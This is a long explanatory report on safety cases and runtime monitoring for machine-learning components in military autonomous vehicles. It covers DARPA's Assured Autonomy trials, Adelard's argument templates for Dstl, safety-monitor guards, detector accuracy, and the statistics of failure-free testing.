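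| Neural network's training images | Test conditions | Violations caught by the network | Violations caught by the model | Safe moments recognised by the network | Safe moments recognised by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 07:30 | 95% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 10:15 | 87% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast, 07:30 | 85% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
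| Clear weather only | Overcast, 12:15 | 1% | 99% | 100% | 80% |
| Clear weather only | Clear, 11:45 | 20% | 80% | 100% | 98% |

The fourth row is the strongest evidence for the method. A network trained only in clear weather missed 99% of the violations under an overcast sky. The model caught nearly all of them, but it also raised false alarms in a fifth of the moments when the aircraft was within the limit. The last row is less encouraging, because the model still missed one violation in five.

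Asaadi and colleagues described themselves as "cautiously optimistic", which seems about right. They reported rates without the number of violations behind them, so the perfect scores are hard to weigh. Every run was a simulation at constant speed. The decision trees also give the model a second interpretation of each image, so some of the improvement may come from having two image readers rather than from the probability calculation. The model is itself partly a product of machine learning and needs its own assurance, and the team left the correctness of its software for future work. (British researchers soon tackled the related question of how to argue that a learned sensor and its safety monitor are safe together.)

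An earlier study by the same team shows how such a calculation can go wrong. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023), first presented in 2019, describes the team's attempt to predict the camera network's error directly. They used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives each prediction a margin of uncertainty, which grows as inputs become less like its training examples. They ran the network on 5,600 images from noon in clear and overcast weather and used 600 of them to train the Gaussian process.

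On the remaining images from those conditions, 68% of the true errors fell within one standard deviation of the prediction and 91% within two. The ideal figures are about 68% and 95%, so the margins were slightly too narrow. The uncertainty rose noticeably in fog and at six in the evening, as it should in new conditions. But it was also large for the first 350 or so images of a drive in clear noon weather, a condition in the Gaussian process's training data. Some true errors there fell outside even the wider margin. The team suspected that its 600 examples had not covered the condition well enough.

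The 2020 study measured the position of the whole aircraft because the controller can steer badly even when the camera network's estimates are accurate. It also replaced the Gaussian process with decision trees, which need less computing power for images.

### Trials on real vehicles

DARPA finished the programme's first phase with demonstrations in air, land and undersea settings. According to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), teams from SGT, Collins Aerospace and the University of California, Berkeley, tried their tools in simulation and on a small Boeing test aircraft. When the software detected an obstacle during taxiing, the aircraft went around it. When something obscured the camera or added noise to its images, the aircraft stopped until it could safely resume. The Collins team also put a simulated defect into the learned component of Boeing's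 taxiing system and published videos of its monitoring software intervening.

The land trial used a Polaris MRZR, a light off-road military vehicle, at the US Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center. HRL Laboratories, a research company, first used mathematical analysis to look for situations in which a neural network would behave unsafely. Its researchers then ran those situations in a simulator to confirm the unsafe behaviour before moving to the vehicle. The MRZR had to follow a planned path and drive around obstacles. A learned component sorted the points from its laser scanner into ground and everything else, so that anything standing up from the ground would count as an obstacle. Another program measured how far the vehicle's behaviour departed from the mathematical model behind the safety proofs.

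This order of work is sensible because engineers can use the analysis to decide where to look, the simulator to check the analysis, and the vehicle to see whether the software works outside simulation. DARPA reported "significant performance improvements" over a baseline system but did not give the number of runs, failures or missed obstacles, so the result could not be used in a safety case as it stands.

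Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an underwater vehicle that inspected seabed equipment without a map. DARPA said the vehicle needed much less time and energy for the mission, but again gave no figures. Neema, the programme's manager, said after these trials that the technology still needed important work before real-world use, including better coverage of hazards and more robustness to changes in the environment.

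### Vanderbilt's automated assurance cases

The taxiing team wrote the argument by hand and automated its evaluation, while researchers at Vanderbilt tried to automate the writing. Their method, described in *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (Ramakrishna, Hartsell and colleagues, 2020), starts with diagrams that show which parts of a system each function depends on. It adds a table of evidence that lists each part, the claim about it, the type of test behind that claim and the assumptions under which the claim holds.

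The software then repeats three operations. "Seal" searches the table for evidence that directly supports a goal and, if it finds any, closes that branch of the argument. Otherwise, "Expand" uses the diagrams to replace the goal with sub-goals for the parts it depends on. "Link" stores finished branches so the software can reuse them elsewhere.

The example is a pair of remote-control cars on an indoor track, where the rear car must brake to avoid hitting the one in front. Expand divides this goal into detecting the front car, measuring the distance to it and applying the brakes. Detection depends on a camera, and distance measurement depends on a laser scanner. Both sensors have test results, so Seal closes those branches. The braking branch runs through wheel slip and speed to a sensor that counts wheel turns, and the argument is complete after six rounds.

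If the software reaches a goal with no evidence, it marks the goal as an orphan and stops until somebody supplies some. This may be its most useful feature, because it would make it harder to present an unfinished safety case as complete, as BAE Systems did with the one for the Nimrod aircraft.

The software would not have found the danger on the Nimrod, though, because that danger came from how the aircraft's parts were arranged. The software builds the argument from a list of parts and their dependencies, and shows that each part does its job.

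People also still make the important judgements. They translate the safety goal into a formal claim, connect each piece of evidence to a part, list the assumptions and decide whether the evidence is sufficient. These steps are easy to get wrong. In the paper's text, the distance between the cars must stay above a safe minimum, but the printed formal claim reverses the inequality. The software takes its sub-goals from the system diagrams, so it could build the same argument under a mistaken claim.

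Ramakrishna and colleagues also propose a confidence score for the finished case. An expert scores features of the evidence between 0 and 1. The laser scanner gets 0.8 for distances up to 3 metres and 0.5 beyond 6 metres, and software gets 0.8 if written in C++ and 0.5 if written in Python. The expert weights these scores by intuition and combines them. A goal that needs all its sub-goals gets the lowest of their scores, and a goal that needs only one of them gets the highest.

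In the example, the software treats a stationary front car and a moving front car as alternatives. The whole case therefore gets the score of whichever situation has better evidence, even though the rear car has to avoid a crash in both. The final number depends on an expert's impressions and on choices like this one, although it looks objective. When the paper appeared, experts still calculated the scores by hand, and the team had yet to build much of the automation into its design software. By then, DARPA had begun a separate programme on automated certification, which took the idea further.

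### The released tools and their uptake

DARPA promised to make the programme's tools public, and many are available through the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal. They include Vanderbilt's ALC Design Studio, for designing vehicles with machine-learning components, Berkeley's VerifAI, for modelling and testing them, and ReSonAte, which estimates how a vehicle's risk changes during operation. The portal has eight entries under formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check a system, and one under assurance cases. The programme seems to have produced more tools for generating evidence than for deciding whether the evidence is enough.

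Some of the tools are still in use or development. *Neural Network Verification Software Tool*, a page on the software index Ecosyste.ms, shows that developers updated Vanderbilt's program for verifying neural networks in January 2026. This suggests that researchers find the program useful, but it is little evidence that the military uses it.

There is no public evidence that any military programme has used these tools to approve a vehicle, aircraft or weapon. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office oversees the testing of major weapons, listed the research in *Assured Autonomy* (2022), but the entry repeats DARPA's description of the programme and mentions no use of its results. Contractors may use some of the tools, but they rarely publish details of their engineering software.

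One likely obstacle was that acquisition staff did not know where the methods belonged in their existing process. Ellis and colleagues, one of whom worked at the Army Research Laboratory, credited the programme with advances in formal verification and monitoring, but wrote that gaps would remain unclear until researchers worked together to fit such methods into systems engineering. They offered their own arrangement as a preliminary attempt.

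The need remained in 2026, when the Air Force asked small companies to develop assurance that works during operation. HigherGov's *Runtime Assured Autonomy* reproduces the request. The intended uses for this assurance include collaborative combat aircraft, which are uncrewed aircraft designed to fly alongside crewed fighters.

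## 2020 to 2021: Britain commissions argument templates for autonomous systems

Dstl hired the safety consultancy Adelard to write argument templates, the reusable parts of a safety case, for autonomous systems that contain machine learning. The templates were meant to help decide whether safety evidence was sufficient, while DARPA's programme concentrated on tools for generating evidence. The result was *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, a 135-page document with no accompanying software. Its templates cover safety requirements, hazard analysis and changes after deployment, as well as a sensor that uses machine learning and the safety monitor that checks it.

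### Drafts and workshops

Engineers often argue that conventional equipment is safe because it complies with detailed standards. Adelard doubted that this would be enough for new technology. It expected future standards to have an "important, yet indirect role" and wanted engineers to base their arguments on how a system behaves, with compliance as one source of evidence among several. Few standards for autonomous systems existed in 2020, and those that did had little record of success.

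The templates rely heavily on requirements. Instead of claiming directly that a sensor is reliable, an engineer claims that it meets a stated list of requirements, which is easier to check. The engineer must then justify the substitution with a side claim, showing that the list adequately captures reliability.

On a short web page from the time, *dstl project*, Adelard promised workshops and publications throughout the work. The team held its first workshop, on requirements for autonomous systems, in June 2020 and another, on sensors and their monitors, in July. Participants came from the MOD, Dstl and outside organisations, and included experts on autonomous systems from the United States and Germany. Their task was to find defeaters, or reasons to doubt an argument. Bloomfield and colleagues then compiled tables showing which claim each doubt affects and how a project might answer it. The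 tables list 18 doubts about requirements, 10 about hazard analysis and 11 about change.

The team was reassured that every doubt raised about requirements already fitted somewhere in the overall case. This is weaker support than it sounds, because almost any doubt fits under a claim as broad as "the requirements are complete". One doubt was that misleading cues from the machine might sway a human operator, which belonged in a human factors template that Adelard had not yet written.

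Adelard issued three drafts between August and November 2020, released the last of them publicly in January 2021 and finished the final version on 26 February. Comments on the public draft seem to have changed little. The final version has the same templates in the same order, is one page shorter and has one more reference. At most eight weeks separated the two, which gave outsiders little time to study a document of this size and reply. In the abstract published with the final version, Bloomfield and colleagues still ask readers for feedback. The workshops had much more influence, as shown by the whole tables in both versions that list doubts raised there.

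### The machines the authors had in mind

Bloomfield and colleagues considered two kinds of machine: a vehicle that carries equipment over roads and grass, but not through marsh or minefields, and a surveillance drone. Both have only passive defences, such as armour plating or the ability to disable themselves, so safety seldom conflicts with military need. The team left out the ethics and law of autonomous warfighting. They called their examples "rather modest" and said this partly reflected how hard it is to justify the safety of machine learning at all.

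Even a supply vehicle can face some conflict between safety and military need. The vehicle was expected to share its surroundings with conventional traffic, members of the public, animals and possibly hostile people, and was meant to be reasonably resistant to attack. For most of its hazards, the simplest safe response is to slow down or stop. But an attacker can exploit a vehicle that halts for anyone who stands in front of it, so a project that expected attackers would need a separate threat analysis.

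The authors say little about human operators. They left the division of work between people and software, and the analysis of operators' tasks, for future work. This is a large omission for British defence, where the safety case has to cover the people who use the equipment. The authors also left out the software and hardware on which a trained model runs, although records of self-driving cars handing control back to their test drivers had persuaded them that faults there matter.

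### The top of the argument

The argument begins with the claim that the system is acceptably safe. Bloomfield and colleagues define this to mean that the system meets all its safety requirements well enough for the appropriate duty holder to sign, under Defence Standard 00-056 and other British defence policy. That normally includes showing that the risk is tolerable and ALARP. Three claims support the one at the top:

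1. The requirements capture all the behaviour that safety depends on.
2. The system meets them when it enters service.
3. It will continue to meet them.

They correspond roughly to the three parts of a traditional British defence safety case, so the structure should be familiar to the people who sign safety cases. The authors added that a novel system may enter service in stages, from trials to operations under various restrictions, and that each stage may need its own approval.

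The argument depends most on the claim about requirements, because a system can meet every requirement for years and still kill someone if the requirements omit a danger.

### The requirements template

In its guidance, the MOD already told programmes to record in the safety case why their safety requirements are appropriate. The template splits this justification into three claims, that the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid. A project needs all three because a clear and detailed requirement can still be the wrong one. The table lists the evidence that Bloomfield and colleagues suggest for each claim and applies the claim to the invented supply vehicle that must stop for people.

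| Claim | Meaning | Suggested evidence | On the supply vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-defined | Each requirement is clear, testable, achievable and up to date | Minutes of a review by qualified people; requirements written in formal or restricted language | "Detect a person at least 15 metres ahead" can be tested; "detect people in good time" cannot |
| Complete | The set covers every identified hazard and all relevant laws, standards and policies | A table linking each hazard to a requirement, and another showing compliance with each standard | If the hazard log includes reversing into someone, a requirement must cover reversing |
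| Valid | Meeting the requirements makes the risk tolerable and ALARP | Risk assessment, simulation and a comparison of possible controls | If the vehicle needs 20 metres to stop, detection at 15 metres is clear but inadequate |

A claim of validity also depends on assumptions about people. Engineers might assume, for instance, that pedestrians always use marked crossings or behave around a driverless vehicle as they do around a driven one. The paper recommends that projects record and review such assumptions. It also warns that the public may tolerate less risk from an autonomous system than from a conventional one.

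Bloomfield and colleagues treat the training data as the source of most of the detailed requirements for the machine-learning component, because the marked images are the most precise specification of what the detector should do. The images should therefore meet the usual standards for requirements. A box marked around a person should enclose the whole body without a wide margin, and everyone marking the images should draw boxes in the same way. The images should represent the weather and terrain in which the vehicle will work, although developers may deliberately over-represent rare events. If the hazard analysis includes somebody crouching in tall grass, engineers should be able to point to a labelled group of images that show it.

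Testing the network on images held back from the same collection can therefore show how well it meets its requirements but can't reveal a fault in the requirements themselves. If nobody photographed a crouching person, the held-back images won't show one either, and someone has to find the gap through hazard analysis or a trial on the ground.

Mathematical proof has a much smaller role here than in DARPA's programme. Adelard had already examined methods for checking that a network's answer stays the same when its input changes very slightly. It concluded that these methods added only limited confidence and that such small changes posed very little risk in practice.

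The suggested answers to defeaters vary in strength. One doubt is that a person reviewing the machine's decisions will tend to agree with it. The authors suggest thorough training, additional checks and clear displays, and a project could measure whether those work. Another doubt is that nobody can identify every hazardous event. The authors' only answer is to search for accident sequences with simulation models, which will help only with objects and behaviour that somebody has thought to include.

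### Carrying a doubt through the argument

Defeaters come in two kinds, a distinction associated with the philosopher John Pollock. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the claim has been properly supported, although it may still be true. (The term has since spread well beyond vehicles, and *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) explains it in very similar words.)

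Suppose the supply vehicle's safety case claims that the detector can spot a crouching person 15 metres away, and the evidence is 200 test images that it classified correctly. If the detector then misses a crouching person in a track trial, that miss is a rebutting defeater, and another 200 correct images would not remove it. The engineers must either withdraw the claim or fix the fault and show that the detector no longer misses people in that situation.

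An undercutting defeater needs no failure at all. In the example that Bloomfield and colleagues work through, engineers can trace a requirement to training images and tests but not to any part of the network. They can therefore show that the detector handles particular cases, but not that it handles every case of that type. For the supply vehicle, their method might go as follows:

1. The engineers add the doubt to the diagram, attached to the claim it weakens. They also justify their list of doubts, for example by citing a review by qualified people.
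2. They run more tests linked to the requirement, with different clothing, light and heights of grass.
3. The tests show that detection becomes unreliable in grass above knee height, so they narrow the requirement to short grass and restrict the vehicle to mown routes.
4. They replace the doubt with a new claim, that the tests cover the conditions on those routes, and attach the results as evidence.
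5. They tell the duty holder about the restriction and train crews to observe it.

The revised safety case makes a weaker claim with better support. The doubt is smaller but remains, because the engineers still can't say which part of the network recognises a person. The paper acknowledges that answering a defeater may only reduce its effect, or may change what the safety case claims.

The template has a place for calculating how much confidence should remain after the doubts have been answered, but Bloomfield and colleagues call the necessary "calculus of confidence" very much a research topic. In many cases, they expect engineers simply to judge that the doubts are no longer significant. That judgement is exposed to the confirmation bias that Leveson described, especially if the same people answered the doubts. As a useful check on this bias, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest writing a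 counter-case that tries to refute the claim.

They also did not say how a project should track its defeaters as the case changes. Their tables record the doubt, the claims it affects and some possible answers, but not who raised it or what would reopen it. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and concluded that engineers still documented defeaters inconsistently and in ways that were hard to audit. They propose a standard card that records who raised the doubt, when it applies, why it matters, how the team answered it and what risk remains. The card also keeps arguments that the team rejected. Gohar and colleagues applied it in two case studies, but have not yet studied whether it helps the engineers who would fill it in.

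### The hazard analysis template

The requirements can be complete only if the hazard analysis behind them is thorough. The template's first three claims about the analysis are that the criteria for judging risk are adequate, the method is appropriate, and the people are qualified and experienced. The other three are that the analysis identifies all the relevant hazards and accidents, all their credible causes, and all the controls that might reduce the risk.

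None of this is specific to machine learning, as Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge. The hard part is supporting the claims. Removing the driver changes the hazards. Fewer people spend time on board, where they might slip or touch something hot, but there is also no driver to notice that the vehicle is behaving oddly and take control. Some causes belong to more than one category. Cold weather, for example, makes surfaces slippery and can also slow the computer.

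Risk criteria often treat people involved with the equipment differently from everyone else, but a vehicle without a driver has no obvious boundary between the two groups. A mechanic who services it is presumably involved, while a soldier who walks past it every morning is harder to classify. The paper proposes setting a clear boundary, agreeing it with qualified people and limiting contact with the vehicle where possible.

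The authors suggest evidence such as approved risk matrices, simulation results, incident reports and an analysis of the operational design domain (the conditions in which the system is designed to work). They let projects use established hazard analysis methods, including Leveson's STPA. They also list minutes of review meetings, which deserve less weight because they don't show that anyone inspected the vehicle.

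One defeater is that hazards differ between deployments. The authors recommend reviewing the analysis before the vehicle moves to a new environment, defining permitted environments precisely enough for crews to check before each mission, and restricting use at first. This is practical if commanders respect the restrictions even when they need supplies moved.

Engineers face a harder problem in estimating how often a machine-learning component will fail. A risk matrix might define a "remote" failure as having a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a year. But engineers can't convert a detector's accuracy on test images into failures per year without knowing how often people step in front of the vehicle and which errors are dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest consulting machine-learning experts, assuming the worst case where necessary, and gaining experience through a limited initial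 deployment.

Limited deployment is among the answers to 10 of the 39 doubts in the requirements, hazard analysis and change tables. It can expose common faults while few people are at risk, but it provides very little evidence about rare ones. If failures occur at a steady rate, ten vehicles running for a year without a failure would support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.3 failures per vehicle per year. Supporting the "remote" figure in the same way would take around 300,000 vehicle-years without a failure. The paper recognises that early operation can temporarily increase risk, and says that deciding whether to accept that risk would probably require a quantitative model.

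The other frequent remedy is to use qualified and experienced people, which is recommended in half of the ten answers about hazard analysis. One of the ten doubts is that such people are hard to find. The suggested response is to train staff and enlarge the team, which is reasonable but slow. It also depends on the MOD's budget, because an individual project can do little about a national shortage of engineers who understand both safety and machine learning.

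### The change template

The change template supports the claim that the system will stay safe in service. Bloomfield and colleagues based it on an international standard for systems that keep changing, and on Adelard's earlier work on autonomous vehicles. The claim has three parts: the agreed changes are adequate, engineers implement and deploy them correctly, and the organisation has arrangements for handling change.

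The paper defines change broadly. A vehicle may need to respond immediately to a failed component or an attack, within months to a security flaw, and over years to new law or worn sensors. Its surroundings may also change while the vehicle stays the same, for example if many more autonomous vehicles begin using the same roads. If the software has a known serious fault, leaving it alone can be more dangerous than updating it, so an assessment should compare the two risks.

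The suggested evidence includes an assessment of each change's effects, plans for repeating tests, records of change control, and regular reviews of incident reports and the hazard log. The reviews should check whether hazards occur as often as the safety case assumed. At the end of each change, somebody must update the case and get it approved again. People revise and sign the argument in the British template, whereas Vanderbilt's software could rebuild an argument automatically and the taxiing aircraft recalculated its confidence during each run.

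For a fleet, the paper recommends introducing an update to a few vehicles first, particularly if it affects a machine-learning component whose behaviour is hard to predict. Several versions will then operate together for a while, so the safety case has to show that they interact safely. The arrangements for managing change may themselves need to change. The paper acknowledges that this could continue indefinitely and covers only one level of it.

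One doubt about change is that engineers may not know which tests to repeat after retraining. The authors propose using the assessment of the change's effects to select tests, then running extra ones for confidence. They expect the tests to show that the new version performs as well as the old one. Results for each operating condition would be more informative than an overall score, but the project would need enough test data for every condition. In the authors' worked diagram for this template, a doubt about retesting remains unresolved even after they add new evidence.

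The system may also change too often for the approval process to keep up. The authors suggest defining acceptable ranges for the parameters that change and using a safety monitor to check performance continuously. A duty holder would then approve a range of behaviour in advance instead of signing for each new version. This could work for a setting such as maximum speed, but it is much less convincing for a retrained network, because its individual numbers have no meaning an engineer could use to set safe limits for them.

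### The authors' own criteria

Bloomfield and colleagues listed six criteria for judging their templates. A template should guide engineers without constraining them or discouraging further thought, and should direct attention to the main difficulties. It should help them explain the principal risks to people without technical training. It should make a convincing case for first use and continued use, and include known problems and counterarguments. A project should be able to produce the evidence the template requires and build the system it describes. The template's scope should be clear.

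The workshops tested whether the templates covered the known problems, at least for requirements and monitors, which participants discussed. The report does not include a safety case written with the templates for a real vehicle, so there is little basis for judging how well they guide engineers. It also does not describe a trial of how well they communicate risk, though it would have been fairly simple to give a duty holder a summary based on the templates and ask what the vehicle was allowed to do. Adelard described the project as "substantially complete" in November 2020 and hoped to support an evaluation afterwards.

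A comparison would take more work but be more useful. Two teams could prepare safety cases for the same vehicle, one with the templates and one without, and an independent group could count the hazards each missed. Without such a comparison, the main evidence for the templates is that experienced engineers wrote them and other experts spent two workshops looking for weaknesses. That is reason enough to try the templates on a project, but not to trust a safety case just because it follows them.

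The authors examined further whether projects could produce the evidence. They reviewed published measurements of how well learned sensors detect vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights, and found that performance had improved greatly over the previous decade but was often still insufficient. They concluded that such a sensor would probably need other protection, so they gave the safety monitor its own template.

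## 2020 to 2021: arguing that a learned sensor and its safety monitor are safe

A safety monitor is a separate part that watches a machine-learning component and triggers a safe response when something crosses a set limit. Engineers may be able to prove much more about a small program that stops the vehicle than about a network with millions of parameters. Nuclear power plants have protection systems of this kind, and most trading venues have processes to prevent extreme price movements. Engineers call it run-time assurance when a simpler, verifiable component is paired with one that they cannot fully verify.

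Bloomfield and colleagues adapted their design from a 2017 standard for unmanned aircraft. Their monitor consists of guards, which detect problems, and recovery functions, which respond to them. They allowed machine learning only in the sensor, because the guards have to be more trustworthy than the part they check. The template has one claim each about the sensor, the guards and the recovery functions. They say this structure is unremarkable. The difficult reasoning is in the side claim, which states that all these parts together deliver the required safety property.

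A monitor is feasible only if engineers can describe a region of operation that is safe, useful and easier to check than the network itself. The monitor must also detect early enough that the vehicle is leaving that region. For the invented supply vehicle, the region could be "in daylight, on mown routes, at up to 18 kilometres per hour", but not "wherever the detector works properly", because nobody can check that.

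### The three guards

| Guard | What it watches | On the supply vehicle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Conditions in which the sensor works badly or has no training | A light meter stops the vehicle at dusk | Subtle changes are hard to measure |
| Health | The state of the network and the stability of its answers | Software alters the image slightly and checks that the detector still finds the person | A network can be steadily wrong |
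| Behaviour | Inputs and outputs, against fixed limits | Software raises an alarm if a person 12 metres ahead vanishes from one image to the next | Errors within the limits get through |

A crude environment guard is easy to build and test. For example, a photocell can detect when the light is too poor for a drone. Detecting subtler changes requires a measure of how far to trust the network on a given image. One study that Bloomfield and colleagues cite compared more than 50 such measures for a single task, estimating depth from pairs of images.

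In one method, the network learns to output a confidence value, *c*, with each prediction. During training, the software replaces the prediction *P* with *cP* + (1 − *c*)*T*, where *T* is the true answer, so a low *c* moves the prediction closer to the truth. If the network gives a real person a score of 0.6 and the true answer is 1, a *c* of 0.5 raises the score to 0.8. A penalty for low confidence stops the network from lowering *c* for every prediction. The confidence values are quite good at flagging unfamiliar images, but they are not probabilities, and engineers have to find a safe threshold by testing and repeat the tests after every change to the network. The value also comes from the same network as the prediction, which is in tension with the decision to keep machine learning out of the guards.

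For the health guard, the paper suggests attribution-based confidence. Software works out which parts of an image contributed most to the network's answer, makes many copies with some of those parts altered, and counts how many copies get the same answer. This works on almost any network and needs no recalibration after retraining. But it measures how stable the answer is, so confidence would be high even if the network wrongly labelled every altered image of an unfamiliar vehicle as a bush.

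Some confidence measures behave in ways a guard's designer might not expect. Conformal prediction compares a new image with past examples and picks the label that fits them best. Its confidence is high when no other label fits well, so an image unlike all the examples gets very high confidence even though the chosen label also fits badly. A second figure, credibility, is low in such cases, so a guard would have to check both. With the popular object detector YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a confidence of 50% might mean that there is an even chance an object is there, or that an object is definitely there but the box around it is badly placed.

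The behaviour guard is probably the least useful of the three for a learned sensor. Engineers can set limits on speed or steering, but seldom on what a camera should see. A tiny change in the image may also greatly change a detector's output, and the guard will miss this if every value stays within its limits.

### Recovery and false alarms

When a guard raises an alarm, the recovery functions may correct the course, reduce speed, halt the vehicle or abandon the mission. If every sensor fails, the simplest plan is to slow down and stop. Bloomfield and colleagues left this branch of the argument undeveloped because the recovery functions are conventional software, which conventional methods can assure.

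Timing deserves more attention because, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out, detecting an anomaly achieves nothing if the response comes too late. Each monitored condition therefore needs a deadline. The supply vehicle takes 5.6 metres to stop, and its safety case allows 10 metres. At 5 metres a second, the vehicle covers the spare 4.4 metres in about 0.9 seconds, so a guard has that long to override a detector that has missed somebody.

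Another side claim is that the guards together catch enough. The authors proposed to support it with modelling and analysis, but cautioned that the model might be wrong, or that an attacker might halt the vehicle at will by crafting inputs that push a confidence value out of range. They also noted that overly sensitive guards could make the wider system unsafe.

They had no measurements of such guards working together. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) supplied some by testing three monitors on a network that finds runways in landing images. One monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude, and another compared brightness and other simple image properties with the training data. Both resemble environment guards. The third resembles a health guard because it looked for unusual values inside the network.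 The table gives results as percentages of all 2,212 test images, using measures from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022).

| Monitors in use | Images with errors that got through | Good images wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% |
| Position and attitude | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Image properties | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Values inside the network | 16.2% | 6.6% |
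| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% |

If the monitors had missed errors independently of each other, about 10.0% of images would have got through with errors. The actual figure was 10.5%, so their misses were close to independent, which is good evidence for combining different kinds of monitor. However, the full set rejected about three good images for every bad one, and Dario and colleagues concluded that this was not good enough for safety-critical systems. They used a small network, simple monitors and synthetic images, so better equipment might do better.

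They also deliberately degraded the images. Under the heaviest noise, the network made errors on 81.6% of images, and the monitor of its internal values let through 76.9%. That monitor takes its input from the same network that the noise disrupted. The image-property monitor let no errors through, but only because it rejected every image.

### The case for the sensor

The sensor template leaves out ordinary hardware questions, such as the effects of heat and humidity, which bench tests can answer. Its claim about the machine-learning component rests on the development process, which gives an initial degree of belief in the component, and on trials, which then raise or lower that belief.

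Engineers can run trials in simulation alone, with real hardware connected to a simulated world, on a test track or in the open. Simulation lets them stage accidents safely and repeat them exactly, but with blocky graphics and impossibly fast pedestrians, a trial may test the wrong thing. Track trials provide real images and some surprises, but engineers can't easily repeat a run or trace a fault. Open trials also put bystanders at risk. The main defeaters are that the trials are too few, too artificial or too easy. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest calculating early how much data is needed to meet the safety target, using several simulators of different fidelity, and recreating faults from known incidents.

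The claims about data are that there is enough of it, that it is varied and checked, and that it contains the right features. These claims could fail if somebody has tampered with the images or if an irrelevant feature dominates. For example, a detector trained at a depot where everyone wears a bright jacket might have learned to find jackets instead of people. The paper recommends adding varied data, giving guidance to the people who label images, and comparing the features in the data set with those in later tests.

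Other defeaters concern training. The network may fit its examples so closely that it does badly on new ones, or the developers may have divided the data poorly between training and checking. Engineers can design tests to expose both problems. An ensemble, which combines the answers of several networks, may be less varied than it looks, and the authors warn that more networks might add complexity for little benefit.

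For two of the template's 18 doubts, the suggested answers are little more than calls for further research, yet a safety case can't establish a failure rate without resolving both. One is that no validated model exists for inferring a sensor's reliability from its test results. The other is that measures of machine-learning performance are hard to compare and combine.

### What the detectors could do

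Accuracy is a poor measure for rare events. If a person appears in 1% of images, a detector that never reports one is 99% accurate. Researchers therefore use recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision, the share of its detections that are correct. Mean average precision summarises both across many settings, and a perfect score is 1.

In 2021 the best score on COCO, a standard collection of photographs of everyday objects, was 0.588. The best average recall was 0.69, even with 100 guesses allowed per image. Bloomfield and colleagues judged this at least ten times worse than a vehicle relying on the detector alone would need. In a comparison in *YOLO26* (2026), the leading model scores 0.599 and the largest YOLO26 model scores 0.563. The paper covers real-time detection and may leave out slower, more accurate models, so its table is a better guide to what can run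 on a vehicle than to the limits of the technology.

Scores also depend heavily on the images. One traffic-light detector reviewed in the paper scored 0.85 on German test data but 0.51 on American and 0.55 on Brazilian data. The effect persists with current models. *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) reports 0.87 for strawberries and 0.68 for blueberries, using the same detector design and training procedure. A COCO score can therefore show that the underlying software is good, but it shows hardly anything about how well a detector will find people on a depot's grass. Extra information can help a great deal. With satellite positioning and a map of where to expect the lights, the traffic-light system found 96% of red lights within 100 metres.

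Tracking people through video gives a detector that misses someone in one image another chance in the next, but this helps less if it keeps missing the same people. On a standard set of pedestrian videos, the best tracker in the authors' table missed 24% of individual appearances and followed 22% of pedestrians for less than a fifth of their time in view. If each appearance had carried an independent 24% chance of being missed, only about 2 in 100 million people in view for 20 images would have been tracked that poorly. The tracker was evidently missing the same people repeatedly, and the authors saw that this cast doubt on any claimed gain from repeated looks.

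### How many trials without a failure

Suppose engineers want to show that a sensor fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters with a person. Each trial is one encounter, and the sensor passes them all. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of passing *n* independent trials would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. Engineers claim 95% confidence when that chance is no more than 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*), which is about 3/*p* when *p* is small.

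Showing that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000 takes roughly 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 with one. The trials must also resemble real use, with each kind of encounter as common as it will be in service, so driving past the same soldier in the same light 30,000 times would not be enough.

Earlier evidence can reduce the number of miles needed. Bloomfield and colleagues point to a method in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019). It starts from a limited belief, such as "we are 90% sure that the design goal has been met", and then assumes the worst about everything else. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended the method, using the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the target. With no earlier evidence,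 a car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. If its makers were already 90% sure that it was a hundred times safer than a human driver, it would need 69 million. If they were only 10% sure, it would need 476 million.

The 90% needs a justification, and a simple, well-verified safety monitor is one of the better ones. The safety argument has to be revisited after retraining, because retraining changes which failures the monitor has to catch. After 69 million miles on the old version, makers who were 99% sure that the new one was no worse would need another 19 million miles. If they were only 80% sure, they would need about 170 million, which is more than the old version had needed.

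### When the sensor and the monitor fail together

Suppose the sensor misses 1 person in 100 and has a monitor that would also miss 1 in 100. The vehicle hits someone only if both fail. The chance of both failing is the sensor's failure rate multiplied by the monitor's failure rate *in the cases where the sensor has failed*.

If the sensor and its monitor each miss 1 in 100 inputs and their failures are independent, the pair misses 1 in 10,000. If both fail on the same inputs, the pair misses 1 in 100, and the monitor does not reduce the miss rate. If the monitor misses one in five of the sensor's failures, the pair misses 1 in 500, twenty times the rate for independent failures.

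Assuming that the sensor and monitor fail independently is tempting because it greatly reduces the testing needed. About 300 trials without a failure support a failure rate of 1 in 100, so a contractor could test each separately, run 600 trials in all, and multiply the two rates to claim that both fail together only 1 time in 10,000. Supporting that claim directly would take about 30,000 trials. The claim rests almost entirely on the assumption of independence, so a reviewer should question that assumption first.

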